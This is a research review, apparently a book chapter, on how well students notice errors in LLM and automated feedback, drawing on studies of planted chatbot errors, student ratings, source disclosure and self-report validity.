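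The effect depends on whether people find out that they were wrong. In the road experiments, it disappeared when people no longer learned after each clip whether they had been right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a reversal. People picked out blue dots from a range of blues and purples, and blue dots then became rare. Those who learned after each answer whether it was right became stricter about what counted as blue, while those who did not became more lenient.

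By analogy, a student who runs the program after each suggestion, and sees that it nearly always works, might stop looking for errors. A student on an essay course, who seldom finds out which comments were false, might stay alert or even start to see errors in sound comments. But knowing that errors are rare may be enough to make people miss them. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which undergraduates classified images of blood cells. The students knew in advance what share of the cells was cancerous, but did not learn whether each answer was right. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Combining seven people's answers by majority vote made this worse, because most people were making the same mistake. Telling students that a tutor is right 93% of the time could have a similar effect.

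No published experiment seems to have tested this with LLM feedback. Both the Barcelona and Duke studies made half of the items false, and neither varied the share. Checking a comment against a program is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a traffic clip, so the effect could be much weaker or absent. If the Barcelona students' criterion shifted as much as in the first road experiment, their false-acceptance rate would rise from 47% to about 75%. The share of accepted feedback that is false would rise only from 4.5% to about 5.8%, because the students would also accept more of the correct feedback.

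A direct test would give two groups of students the same false comments, mixed with few correct comments for one group and many for the other. It would need many students, because someone who judges 40 comments, 7% of them false, sees only about three false ones. Forty comments may also be too few for a student to learn that false ones are rare.

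## Noticing errors without being asked to judge

The students in Barcelona and at Duke had reason to look for errors because the researchers asked them whether each item was correct. Students who use a chatbot for homework help are not asked this. They want to understand the topic or finish the exercise, and they will notice an error only if something in the reply makes them stop and question it.

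Suppose a student asks a chatbot why the mean and the median of 2, 9 and 4 differ. The chatbot replies that the mean is 5 and the median is 9, because the low value of 2 pulls the mean down. The student knows how to find a median, so if a researcher asked whether 9 is the median, the student would sort the numbers, get 4 and reject the reply. But the student asked about the gap, and the reply explains it neatly, so they may well accept the 9 without checking. They would then learn the wrong lesson, because the high value of 9 actually pulls the mean above the median.

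Psychologists call a similar lapse the Moses illusion. When asked how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, even though the Ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested the illusion in four experiments with 914 people, using multiple-choice questions that always included the correct answer. Offering money reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort can't be the main cause. But a trivia question takes a few seconds and a student may spend several minutes on a chatbot's reply, so researchers have to observe students while they learn to find out how often they miss errors.

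### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether 177 college students and adult learners would notice a chatbot's errors without being asked to judge each reply. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, placed it in a learning environment similar to Coursera's, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. Participants worked through practice problems, using the chatbot as they saw fit, and also had an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button under it for reporting problems. The researchers told participants to report any issue they noticed and offered a small bonus to encourage them.

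Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the university where Li works. When they encountered errors, their average accuracy on the practice problems was between 25% and 30%, compared with between 60% and 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

The errors were therefore associated with a drop of at least 30 percentage points. The study was a quasi-experiment, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups purely at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the drop. The groups would have to be very different to explain all of it. Undetected errors also lowered self-efficacy, or learners' belief in their own ability, perhaps because learners blamed themselves for the wrong answers.

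The instruction, the button and the bonus all hinted that the chatbot might be wrong. Most students at home get no such hints, so the 15% may be too high for everyday use. The errors were also planted, and those a model makes on its own might be easier or harder to spot.

Students in the Duke study, who were asked to judge each solution, rejected 92% of the wrong ones. Being asked may not explain the whole gap between that figure and the 15%, because the Duke students were engineers judging multiple-choice physics, while many of the statistics learners were new to their topic. People also miss errors when they are asked to judge. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors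 that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. To isolate the effect of being asked, researchers would have to give the same chatbot replies to two similar groups and ask only one group for verdicts.

The learners' accounts suggest why they caught so few errors. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This saves an expert a lot of time, but a beginner has little knowledge for a false statement to conflict with. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Some groups, including people with little experience of chatbots, were more vulnerable. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team later tried shorter and less certain replies.

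### Errors that students notice but do not report

Learners may notice an error without flagging it because they doubt themselves, think it too small to matter, or silently correct it and move on. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compares how computer science students react to tutors they perceive as human or as AI. Students who noticed a mistake thought less of the tutor, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down. One student said a piece of code discarded everything except strings, when it discarded the strings, and the AI tutor accepted this description. The student realised this only on seeing the sample answers, and then called the tutor's mistake "expected" because, in the student's view, AI doesn't remember much.

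Other students argue with the model. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' own accounts, reports that when students correct the model, it can repeat the error or apologise without really fixing it. After a few such attempts, a student may stop correcting it. These accounts can include only errors that students eventually noticed, so they are a poor guide to how many errors students missed.

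The practice scores in the statistics study put a rough limit on how many learners could have noticed errors without reporting them. Suppose that learners who noticed an error did as well as the group without errors, at about 63%, and that everyone else got the problems wrong. About 44% of learners would then have had to notice to produce the overall accuracy of 27.5% (0.275 / 0.63). That is nearly three times the reporting rate. But some people who miss an error will still answer correctly. If one in five did, the share who noticed would fall to about 17%, close to the share who reported. The estimate could also be too low, because a learner may sense that a reply is wrong without being able to work out the right answer. Even so, these scores make it seem unlikely that most learners noticed the errors and did not report them.

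The 15% also describes only how learners treated false replies. Without the rate at which they reported correct ones, it can't give a d′.

Researchers can look at what students change in their work instead of relying on what students report. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied eighth-grade science students who wrote essays about a simulated roller coaster. PyrEval, an automatic system that is not a chatbot, checked each essay for six ideas and gave the student a chart showing which ones it had found. Students knew that the feedback might be wrong, and the chart included an estimate of its accuracy. The researchers checked PyrEval's 360 verdicts on 60 first drafts, found that 91 were wrong, and compared the drafts with the revised essays.

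| Verdict in the chart | Was the idea in the essay? | Cases | Student revised that idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No | 81 | about 58 (72%) |
| Missing | Yes | 24 | 22 (92%) |
| Found | No | 67 | 15 (22%) |

The figures for the 81 correct "missing" verdicts are calculated from the paper's total of 105 such verdicts, of which students addressed 76.1%. Students acted on false claims that an idea was missing at least as often as on true ones, so their revisions show no sign that they could tell the two apart. But they may have acted on the false claims this often because rewording an idea is easier than adding one they don't understand. Dey and colleagues also counted any update to an idea as addressing the feedback, so a student who thought the idea was already there and reworded it for the system to find would be counted the same as one who believed the feedback.

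The 52 false assurances that students left alone are just as ambiguous. Some students may have wondered whether the idea was really there and decided that it was, while others probably never looked. False assurance seems to do more damage because students may not check it. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied an automatic grader of short explanations of code. According to Orgill's (2026) summary, marking wrong answers as right harmed learning because students were less likely to notice the grader's mistakes.

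### Votes on programming feedback

Teaching software often lets students vote on feedback, which takes much less work than running an experiment. In the web development course described in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, students could mark each message from GPT-4o, which was labelled as AI-written, as Good or Poor. They cast only 14 Good votes and 31 Poor ones, although the main analysis alone covered 1,925 cases of a student receiving such feedback on an assignment.

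The median Good vote was on a student's first submission, and the median Poor vote was on the eighth. Assignments with a Good vote took a median of 3 attempts and under three minutes to solve after the first submission, compared with 7.5 attempts and about 17 minutes for those with a Poor vote. Students also saw the logs of the failed tests, so by the eighth submission they had plenty of evidence that the advice wasn't working, even if they had noticed nothing wrong when they read it. A Poor vote may therefore reflect frustration more than noticing an error, and a Good vote on the first submission may show only that the advice sounded sensible.

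The researchers read the messages that had received Poor votes. They found the twelve misplaced criticisms and seven overlooked failures described earlier, twelve fixes for an older version of the technology, and four cases where the model had named the wrong issue and missed the real one. Only three cases were correct feedback. So when students chose to vote Poor, the message usually had something wrong with it. However, the researchers knew how students had voted when they read the messages, which may have made them more likely to find faults.

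These votes can't show how many of the faulty messages students noticed. Finding out would require checking the messages with Good votes and the far larger number with no vote. A false message that completely convinced a student would have been more likely to get a Good vote, or none, than a Poor one.

### 962 outputs rated by students

In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) avoided missing votes by making ratings part of the coursework. At the University of Sydney, 145 first-year software engineering students kept journals of their AI use over ten weeks. For each exchange, they recorded the prompt, the reply and how they had checked it, and rated the reply as perfect, slightly flawed or containing major hallucinations. The students rated 790 of the 962 replies perfect (82%), 167 slightly flawed (17%) and 5 as containing major hallucinations (0.5%).

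Either the AI made very few serious errors or the students missed most of them. The ratings alone cannot distinguish these possibilities:

share flagged = qD + (1 − q)A

Here q is the share of outputs that really contain a major error, D is the share of those that students flag, and A is the share of the other outputs that they flag by mistake. The journals give only the left-hand side. Even if students never flagged an output by mistake, the same five flags could mean very different things:

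| Outputs that really had major errors | Flagged | Share of errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% |

If all five flags were mistaken, students would have detected none of the errors. Someone other than the students has to check the outputs to find out how many errors they detected. The journals contain the replies, so experts could check a random sample, much as two coders screened the feedback in the study by Herklotz and colleagues in Munich.

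The students were not necessarily gullible, since very low error rates do occur. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. The tutors flagged factual errors in only 5 of 3,617 drafts (0.1%). This is a better estimate of the model's error rate than a student's rating would be, because the tutors knew the subject and were checking for errors. It could still be too low, because tutors can miss errors too, and some are easy to read past. In one of the five drafts, LearnLM asked a student to explain how they had got 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3.

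The journals also gave students a reason to choose "perfect", because any other rating required them to describe what they had done about the problem. Shakiba and Chaffey acknowledge that this may have influenced the ratings. Only 25 of the 145 students used both "perfect" and "slightly flawed" during the ten weeks. Some of the rest may have recorded very few exchanges, but others probably chose their rating out of habit. Students were 0.43 points less confident in their evaluation, on a five-point scale, when they called an output slightly flawed than when they called it perfect, which suggests that criticising an output felt riskier than approving it.

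Students described 172 occasions when they had stepped in. In 128 of these, the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or too complex. Only 29 involved something incorrect, or 3% of all the outputs. The course was about requirements and design, where an output can be true but useless to the project. Changing such an output takes judgement, but it gives little evidence of whether the student would notice a false statement.

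### When a test reveals the fault

Students don't need to notice an error themselves if they can see a failed test. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described in words what a program should do, GPT-4o mini wrote the code, and the platform ran it on hidden tests. If the code passed, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. If the code already failed a test, students received it unchanged. In both cases they could see a failed test. The researchers had also warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes.

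The data cover 917 students and 2,636 sessions, each one student's work on one problem. When the first code in a session contained an inserted bug, the student's next step succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the error was the model's own. The researchers don't treat this as a fair comparison of difficulty. The platform inserted bugs only into working programs, so there was usually one small error to fix, whereas the model's own failures often came from a misunderstanding of the task.

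The 90% also includes successes that required no understanding of the bug. When a student responded by writing a new prompt, the step counted as successful if the model's next program would have passed without the new bug the platform inserted. The results for students who edited the code themselves are more informative. These students repaired 92% of the inserted bugs and 63% of the model's own errors before turning to the model again. The median repair of an inserted bug changed only four characters.

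These students did far better than the statistics learners, with their 15%, but their task was much easier. They knew the program was wrong, could see a test it failed, and could rerun it after each change. The statistics learners first had to suspect a reply that looked fine. The two studies differ in too many ways to measure how much this matters, but their results fit the idea that beginners can often deal with a small error once they know it is there.

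The Auckland platform could measure noticing if it hid the test results until students handed in a program they were satisfied with. The bugs still in those programs would be the ones students had missed or failed to fix. The platform would also have to show many more correct programs. In the original study, students saw working code on only about 7% of turns, so a student who assumed every program had a bug would nearly always have been right.

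## What a usefulness rating measures

Researchers often just ask students how useful the feedback was, which takes less preparation than planting errors or withholding test results. A student who gives a 4 out of 5 may mean that the feedback was true, that it was easy to follow, that it helped them finish the exercise, or that it taught them something. A single score seems reasonable for good feedback, which usually has all four qualities, but when feedback has only some of them, the score doesn't show which.

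### Four reasons for a high score

Suppose the loop in the averaging program skips the first mark, and a model correctly comments that "the iteration domain omits the zeroth index". A student in the second week of a Python course may have no idea what this means, leave the program unchanged and give the comment a 1. That rating is fair, but it doesn't measure whether the comment is true.

Suppose students receive the false remark that the loop runs past the end of the list and the program will crash. A careful student checks this by adding a line that prints the position on each pass. For the marks 4, 6 and 8, the program prints 1 and 2 and doesn't crash, so the student knows the remark is wrong. But the student also notices that position 0 is missing, changes the start of the loop and gets the correct average of 6. They might well give the remark a 5 because it led them to the bug. Another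 student believes the remark, shortens the loop, and also gives it a 5 because the explanation was clear. The rating doesn't show which student recognised that the remark was wrong.

Feedback can also help students finish an exercise without learning from it. If the model only supplies the corrected line, a student can paste it in, pass the tests and be grateful, then make the same mistake when they write a loop the next week.

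What a rating measures also depends on when students are asked. Straight after reading a comment, a student can judge whether it is clear and sounds plausible. After running the program, they can judge whether it helped. Whether they learned anything becomes clear only later, when they face a similar problem alone, and a test would measure that better than their own opinion.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by asking about usefulness and accuracy separately, so that a student can call feedback accurate but useless. *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025) describes a survey that did this a week or two after students had written their arguments, with a six-point question on usefulness and a four-point question on accuracy. The two averages are hard to compare, though, because the scales have different lengths and labels.

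### When only believers give a rating

In Barcelona, only students who believed the feedback were asked to rate it, which distorted the averages. Restricting ratings this way can also make a successful warning look like a failure.

Suppose 100 students read a false comment. Ten are fully convinced and would rate it 5. Another 30 are half convinced, accept it and would rate it 3. The other 60 reject it and would rate it 1. The teacher then warns a second, similar group of 100 that the model makes mistakes, and in this group the half-convinced students also reject the comment.

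| | Students who accept the comment | Mean rating from those who accept | Mean rating from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 40 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| With the warning | 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The warning has prevented three-quarters of the false acceptances. But if a researcher asks only the students who still believe the false comment to rate it, its score will rise from 3.5 to 5.0, because only its most enthusiastic readers are left. Asking every student avoids this problem and takes no extra effort.

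Average usefulness ratings can also rise because dissatisfied students stop giving them. In an online system for the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students, participants could work through six problems in a fixed order and rate the feedback on each. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) reports 36 ratings for the first problem, 8 for the second and 4 for the sixth. The sixth problem had the highest mean usefulness, 4.8. Students who had found the earlier feedback useless had probably left by then, though the feedback on that problem may also have been excellent.

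### Correct and incorrect physics feedback

The Olympiad study is valuable because Maus and colleagues asked students about usefulness and correctness separately, and then checked the feedback themselves. GPT-4o commented on a student's solution, the student revised it, and the model commented again. To keep the feedback accurate, the researchers gave the model a list of the concepts, formulas and steps that a good solution to each problem should contain. Students then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the feedback had helped them understand and work on the problem, and, separately, that it "appeared to be factually correct".

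The 64 ratings, from 38 students, averaged 3.6 for usefulness and 4.4 for correctness, so students treated these as different questions. Their written comments suggest why usefulness scored lower. Twelve students complained that the feedback didn't adapt to their own approach, and one wrote that the system had steered them to a more complicated method when their own would have worked.

Two raters examined the feedback and found at least one error in 13 of the 64 cases (20%). The errors included calculation slips, wrong concepts and missing terms. In two cases the system had rejected a correct solution because the student had drawn the axes unusually. Only two students mentioned an error in their written comments.

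Maus and colleagues used the first problem, where each rating came from a different student, to test whether the correctness ratings reflected these errors. The 27 students who received correct feedback rated its correctness 4.3 on average, and the 9 who received incorrect feedback rated theirs 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

The test statistic can be converted into a measure of how well the ratings separate correct from incorrect feedback. Pairing every student who had correct feedback with every student who had incorrect feedback gives 243 pairs (27 × 9). The student with correct feedback gave the higher rating in 61% of these pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and the Barcelona figure was about 71%. But with only nine students in one group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the students may have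 been unable to spot the errors, or as good at spotting them as the students in Barcelona.

The ratings may also understate what students noticed. Each rating covered two rounds of feedback, so a student who spotted a small arithmetic error in otherwise sound advice could reasonably still give a 4. Maus and colleagues suggest that even strong physics students accepted the feedback without much critical thought. That may be true, but asking students about each claim in the feedback would test this better than asking for one score for the whole exchange.

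### Learning from feedback that contains errors

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct experiment on whether false feedback teaches students less. It randomly assigned 252 learners on an online mathematics platform to four groups, all of which worked on twelve problems covering three learning objectives. Three groups received LLM feedback, which was accurate for one group, contained errors in half of the instances for another, and contained errors in every instance for the third. A control group received no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the improvement in their scores was the learning gain.

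| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Learning gain | Higher than in the control group with 0% errors and with 100% errors |
| Time on task | Higher than in the control group with 100% errors |
| Confusion | Higher than in the control group with 100% errors |
| Perceived accuracy | Lower the more errors the feedback contained |
| Perceived usefulness | Reported in two incompatible ways |

Learners whose feedback was always faulty improved more than learners who had no feedback. The group with errors in half of its feedback did not improve significantly.

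The extended abstract that Steinbach and colleagues published in July 2025 contradicts itself on usefulness. It states that learners with 100% errors found the feedback more useful than the groups with 0% and 50% did, but a few sentences later it states that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The abstract alone is therefore not enough to cite the experiment as evidence for either direction.

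In either case, usefulness ratings would conflict with another measure. If usefulness rose, learners rated the feedback they considered least accurate as the most useful. If it fell, they gave the lowest usefulness ratings to feedback that still left them better off than no feedback did. The second reading fits Steinbach and colleagues' conclusion that experiments on learning are needed because students' impressions can mislead.

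Their explanation for the learning gain is that learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so thought about it more deeply. Perceived accuracy fell as errors increased, which gives some support to the claim that learners noticed them. But this shows a general suspicion, and a learner can suspect an explanation without knowing which line is wrong.

The rest of the explanation is weaker. Learners whose feedback had 100% errors spent more time, but they were also more confused and may have been stuck for some of it. Learners with accurate feedback gained without a significant increase in time. Even if the learners who spent the most time also learned the most, they might have been the most motivated.

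The result for the group with 50% errors is the hardest to explain. These learners should have gained both from the accurate feedback, which helped the group that received nothing else, and from noticing the errors, which supposedly helped the group with errors on every problem. Perhaps learners who meet an error every time stop relying on the feedback and work things out for themselves, while learners who find it right half the time keep trusting it. This would resemble how people miss more targets in a search when the targets are rare. The result may also be due to chance. With about 63 people per group, one of two groups with the same true gain can easily show a significant improvement while the other does not. Comparing the 50% and 100% groups directly would be more informative than comparing each with the control group.

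Another, simpler explanation doesn't require learners to notice errors. Feedback on 3x + 5 = 20 might tell a learner to subtract 5 from both sides, giving 3x = 15, and then to divide by 3, giving x = 4. The answer should be 5, but the method is right, so a learner who never spots the error could still solve the next equation correctly.

Two experiments in *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) fit this account. Participants practised high-school mathematics problems with different kinds of help, then answered similar new questions alone. In the first experiment, people who saw LLM explanations learned more than people who saw only the correct answers, especially if they had tried the problem before reading the explanation. In the second, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned less than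 those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answers.

Kumar and colleagues tested learners on new questions, so memory of particular answers alone can't explain the benefit. Steinbach and colleagues used the same questions before and after, so it's unclear how far the gain would carry over to other problems. Practice at the test can't explain that gain, because the control group took the same test.

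The two experiments also had different baselines. Doing better than people who saw only the right answer is more impressive than doing better than people who saw nothing. But if Kumar's learners could see the right answer next to a faulty explanation, the mismatch would have revealed the error. A student alone with a chatbot has no right answer to compare. Kumar's result also concerns mistakes in arithmetic rather than method. If the explanation had told learners to divide 20 by 3 and then subtract 5, a learner who absorbed that method would have got the next equation wrong too.

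Neither result shows that false feedback is harmless. Learners whose statistics chatbot had planted errors solved less than half as many practice problems as those whose chatbot made none. That score measured their performance with the chatbot's help, whereas Steinbach and Kumar measured what people could do afterwards. The learner who copies x = 4 gets the exercise wrong but may still have learned how to solve equations. A usefulness rating could follow either outcome, and a researcher who has only the rating can't tell which.

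To test whether noticing errors deepens learning, researchers could ask half of the learners to look for a mistake in each explanation and the other half to read as usual, giving both groups the same amount of time. The learners who search should gain more from faulty explanations if noticing errors helps, but searching should make little difference if they learn mainly from the correct parts.

### Students' ratings and experts' ratings

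Comparing students' ratings with experts' ratings of the same feedback can also show what the students' ratings measure. In *Can students judge like experts?*, Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026) first assessed 979 pieces of feedback from humans and AI with a scoring guide for teaching quality. Human and AI feedback scored about equally, and both were weak on metacognition, meaning advice on how to plan and monitor one's own work. The researchers then compared experts' assessments with those of 472 science and engineering students. The students' ratings depended more on how credible they thought the provider was than on how good the feedback was. This held across years of study, genders and subjects.

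The teaching researcher Mirjam Glessmer (2026) reports in her summary, *Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2025)*, that students could recognise poor feedback from humans but were less critical of poor feedback from AI. She also lists the scoring guide's categories, which are the current state of the work, the next steps, strategy, self-regulation and praise, with incorrectness and ambiguity as warning signs.

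Only one of these categories is about truth. A comment could describe the work clearly, propose a next step and praise the student sensibly, and still name a bug that doesn't exist. A student may also disagree with an expert for reasons unrelated to spotting errors, such as whether feedback should include advice on planning. The model had the correct solution in its prompt, which should have reduced the number of false statements for students to notice. So the study is good evidence that students and teachers value different things in feedback, but weaker evidence about whether students can tell true feedback from false. For that question, agreement on incorrectness alone would matter most.

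Ruwe and Kuklick (2026), in *Quality counts?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about students. They showed 173 university students feedback at two quality levels and told some that it came from educators and others that it came from LLMs. The weaker feedback assessed the student's performance and gave a definition. The better feedback added worked examples and references to the text. Students preferred the better feedback whichever source they were told it came from, although they trusted LLMs less than educators.

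The two results are compatible because students can see that feedback contains worked examples without knowing the subject. Telling whether an example is correct is much harder, and students might well rate false feedback with three worked examples above a true one-line remark. To test this, researchers would need to vary elaboration and truth independently.

### When students learn who wrote the feedback

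Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, had 472 students evaluate human and AI feedback before and after learning which was which. Ratings of the AI feedback fell, and students' preference for human feedback grew. These changes don't necessarily mean that the students had become more critical. This study and *Can students judge like experts?* probably used the same students, since both had 472 and the author lists overlap, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

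For *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) recruited 91 psychology students at a British university and analysed data from 82. Each student saw three pieces of feedback on their own statistics assignment: one written by a teaching assistant, one written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a version of the teaching assistant's feedback revised by Claude. Students rated each piece from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, guessed who had written it, then learned the answer and rated it again.

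| Feedback written by | Usefulness before → after | Genuineness before → after | Credibility of provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.12 → 4.03 | 4.11 → 3.67 | 3.28 |
| Teaching assistant | 3.17 → 3.25 | 3.19 → 3.32 | 4.18 |
| Assistant, revised by AI | 4.03 → 3.99 | 3.82 → 3.84 | 4.04 |

The paper's abstract describes a strong bias against AI after disclosure, which is true of the credibility ratings. Genuineness ratings also fell noticeably, but usefulness ratings barely changed, and the change was not significant. Even knowing the source, students rated the AI feedback about 0.8 points more useful than the assistant's, while rating the AI about 0.9 points less credible. Each assistant had about 30 students to comment on, so the assistants' feedback may have been less detailed.

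The usefulness scale helps explain how students could hold both views. Zhang and colleagues calculated usefulness from how relevant, informative and applicable students found the feedback, and a false comment can seem to be all three. Students rated whether the feedback was factual on a separate objectivity scale, which also covered whether it was precise and fair. The AI feedback's objectivity rating fell only from 4.11 to 4.01.

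The feedback, including any errors in it, was the same before and after disclosure, and students had learned nothing new about statistics in between. A fall in the rating must therefore come from what they think of AI or from being asked twice. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because only the AI feedback was rated less genuine after disclosure.

In an experiment in a German seminar for trainee primary teachers, students wrote about a poem and how it changed their view of German grammar, then received feedback from either their teacher or the open model Llama 3. Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback on Feedback*, found that the source made little difference to students' opinions of the feedback as long as they didn't know it, except where the model repeated itself. Students also couldn't tell which source they had. When the researchers asked them to assume that the feedback was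 automatic, many became resistant to it. This resistance can hardly have come from finding mistakes, because the teacher intended the feedback to stimulate thought rather than sort answers into right and wrong, so it contained little that could be factually wrong.

Like a general warning, a label that lowers all ratings equally makes students stricter but no better at telling true comments from false ones. Suppose students rate true comments 4.4 and false ones 4.0, and after disclosure these ratings fall to 3.9 and 3.5. The gap is still 0.4. If only the false comments had dropped, say to 2.5, the label would have prompted useful checking. To detect this, a study needs to collect ratings of both true and false feedback under each label. Ruwe and Kuklick's design comes close, but its flawed feedback would need to contain errors instead of lacking examples.

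This also resolves an apparent conflict in the work of Nazaretsky and her colleagues. Students rated AI feedback lower once they knew its source, but they were also less critical of it when it was poor. A student who gives every AI comment a 3 would show both patterns, because a 3 is too low for good comments and too high for poor ones.

Labelling feedback as AI or human may affect what students do as well as what they say about it. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 people a programming tutorial in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all of the feedback. Some were told that it came from an AI and others from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed it came from a human spent about 16 minutes on each module, compared with 12 for people who waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI. The two groups' helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly.

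Morris and Maes conclude that ratings and behaviour diverge, but the evidence for this is thin. Believers also gave higher ratings (4.44 against 4.21), and the difference in time did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes. The main analysis also left out 23 of the 50 people told that a human was reviewing their work, because they did not believe it. Those 23 wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew that their feedback came from an AI. Believers may therefore have been more engaged from the start, although the two groups looked alike in experience and attitudes beforehand.

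A label can also affect students' behaviour, which makes behaviour harder to use as a measure of error detection. If students revise less after feedback marked as AI-written, they may have found mistakes in it, or they may just care less about pleasing a machine.

### What to collect with a rating

Usefulness ratings show whether students like a tool, which probably affects whether they keep using it. If a teacher has already checked that two versions of a feedback system are about equally accurate, it makes sense to prefer the one that students find more useful. Low ratings with a written reason can also help developers find faults. In the Physics Olympiad, students' complaints drew attention to a weakness of the system, which was built around one standard solution and sometimes rejected valid alternatives.

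None of these purposes requires the rating to measure truth. To find out whether students recognise false feedback, researchers need an expert's verdict on each claimed issue, or a test that settles it. They also need to ask each student whether the claim is true before asking about usefulness, so that a general feeling of having been helped doesn't influence the answer. Every student should then rate the feedback, including those who rejected it. A student who marks a claim as false and still rates it 5 may have printed the loop positions and found the real bug, which a short follow-up question would reveal.

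Researchers can find out whether the feedback helped by comparing students' work before and after it. To find out whether students learned, they need a new problem that students solve later without help, and a comparison group that had different feedback or none. This takes more work than asking one question on a five-point scale, but some of the data may already exist. The Olympiad system, for example, prompted students for a revised solution after the first round of feedback. Where that feedback contained an error, comparing the student's two solutions would show whether the student had carried the error into the revised solution.

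## What students' explanations reveal

A student's work before and after feedback shows what they changed, but not why. Suppose three students read the false remark that the loop in the averaging program runs past the end of the list, and none of them shortened the loop. One ran the program and saw that it didn't crash. Another thought that AI is usually wrong about code. The third didn't understand the remark. Only the first found out that the remark was false, and researchers need to know what the students were thinking to tell them apart.

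Researchers can ask students to think aloud while they read the feedback and work on the program, to write down their reasons after they decide, or to give a reason as part of the decision. In the last case, students know while deciding that they will have to justify their choice. The timing matters because people may not know why they decided as they did, and having to give a reason may change what they decide.

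### Whether people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

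Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would, rather than by consulting any memory of making it. They tested this in another study, where participants read a job application, judged the applicant, and reported how far each of five facts, such as her looks or her academic record, had influenced them. Other people, who had never seen the application, guessed how such facts would affect them. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about what influenced judgements of the applicant's intelligence, but the participants' reports had little or no relation to what influenced their judgements of how likeable, sympathetic or flexible she seemed. So people can give the right reason for a judgement without any special insight into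 their own minds.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended some kinds of verbal report. People can put what they are attending to directly into words because it is in short-term memory. Only part of it passes into long-term memory, and people who retrieve it later may fill the gaps by inference. A student who mutters "position 1, position 2, where's 0?" is reporting a thought as it occurs, while one who explains the same judgement ten minutes later has to reconstruct it.

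Their theory also predicts that putting a thought into words will at most slow people down, but that explaining it requires extra thinking and may change what they do. In a 1973 experiment they describe, 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as 20 who worked in silence, though they took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) made people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs. These people needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. A follow-up study found a similar improvement when people thought of their reasons without saying them.

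The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people why they had done something seconds or minutes earlier, and they grant that people might report a process accurately if interrupted during it. Ericsson and Simon add that nobody could have answered some of the questions from memory, such as how they would have reacted to a different story. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts therefore apply mainly to reasons that students write after deciding, while Ericsson and Simon's defence applies mainly to thinking aloud. The Tower of Hanoi result applies to reasons that researchers require during the decision. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also disputes Nisbett and Wilson's evidence, arguing that their review was selective and that their participants may have been responding to what the experimenter seemed to expect. In *How something can be said about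 Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article was very widely cited but that no research programme was continuing its work.

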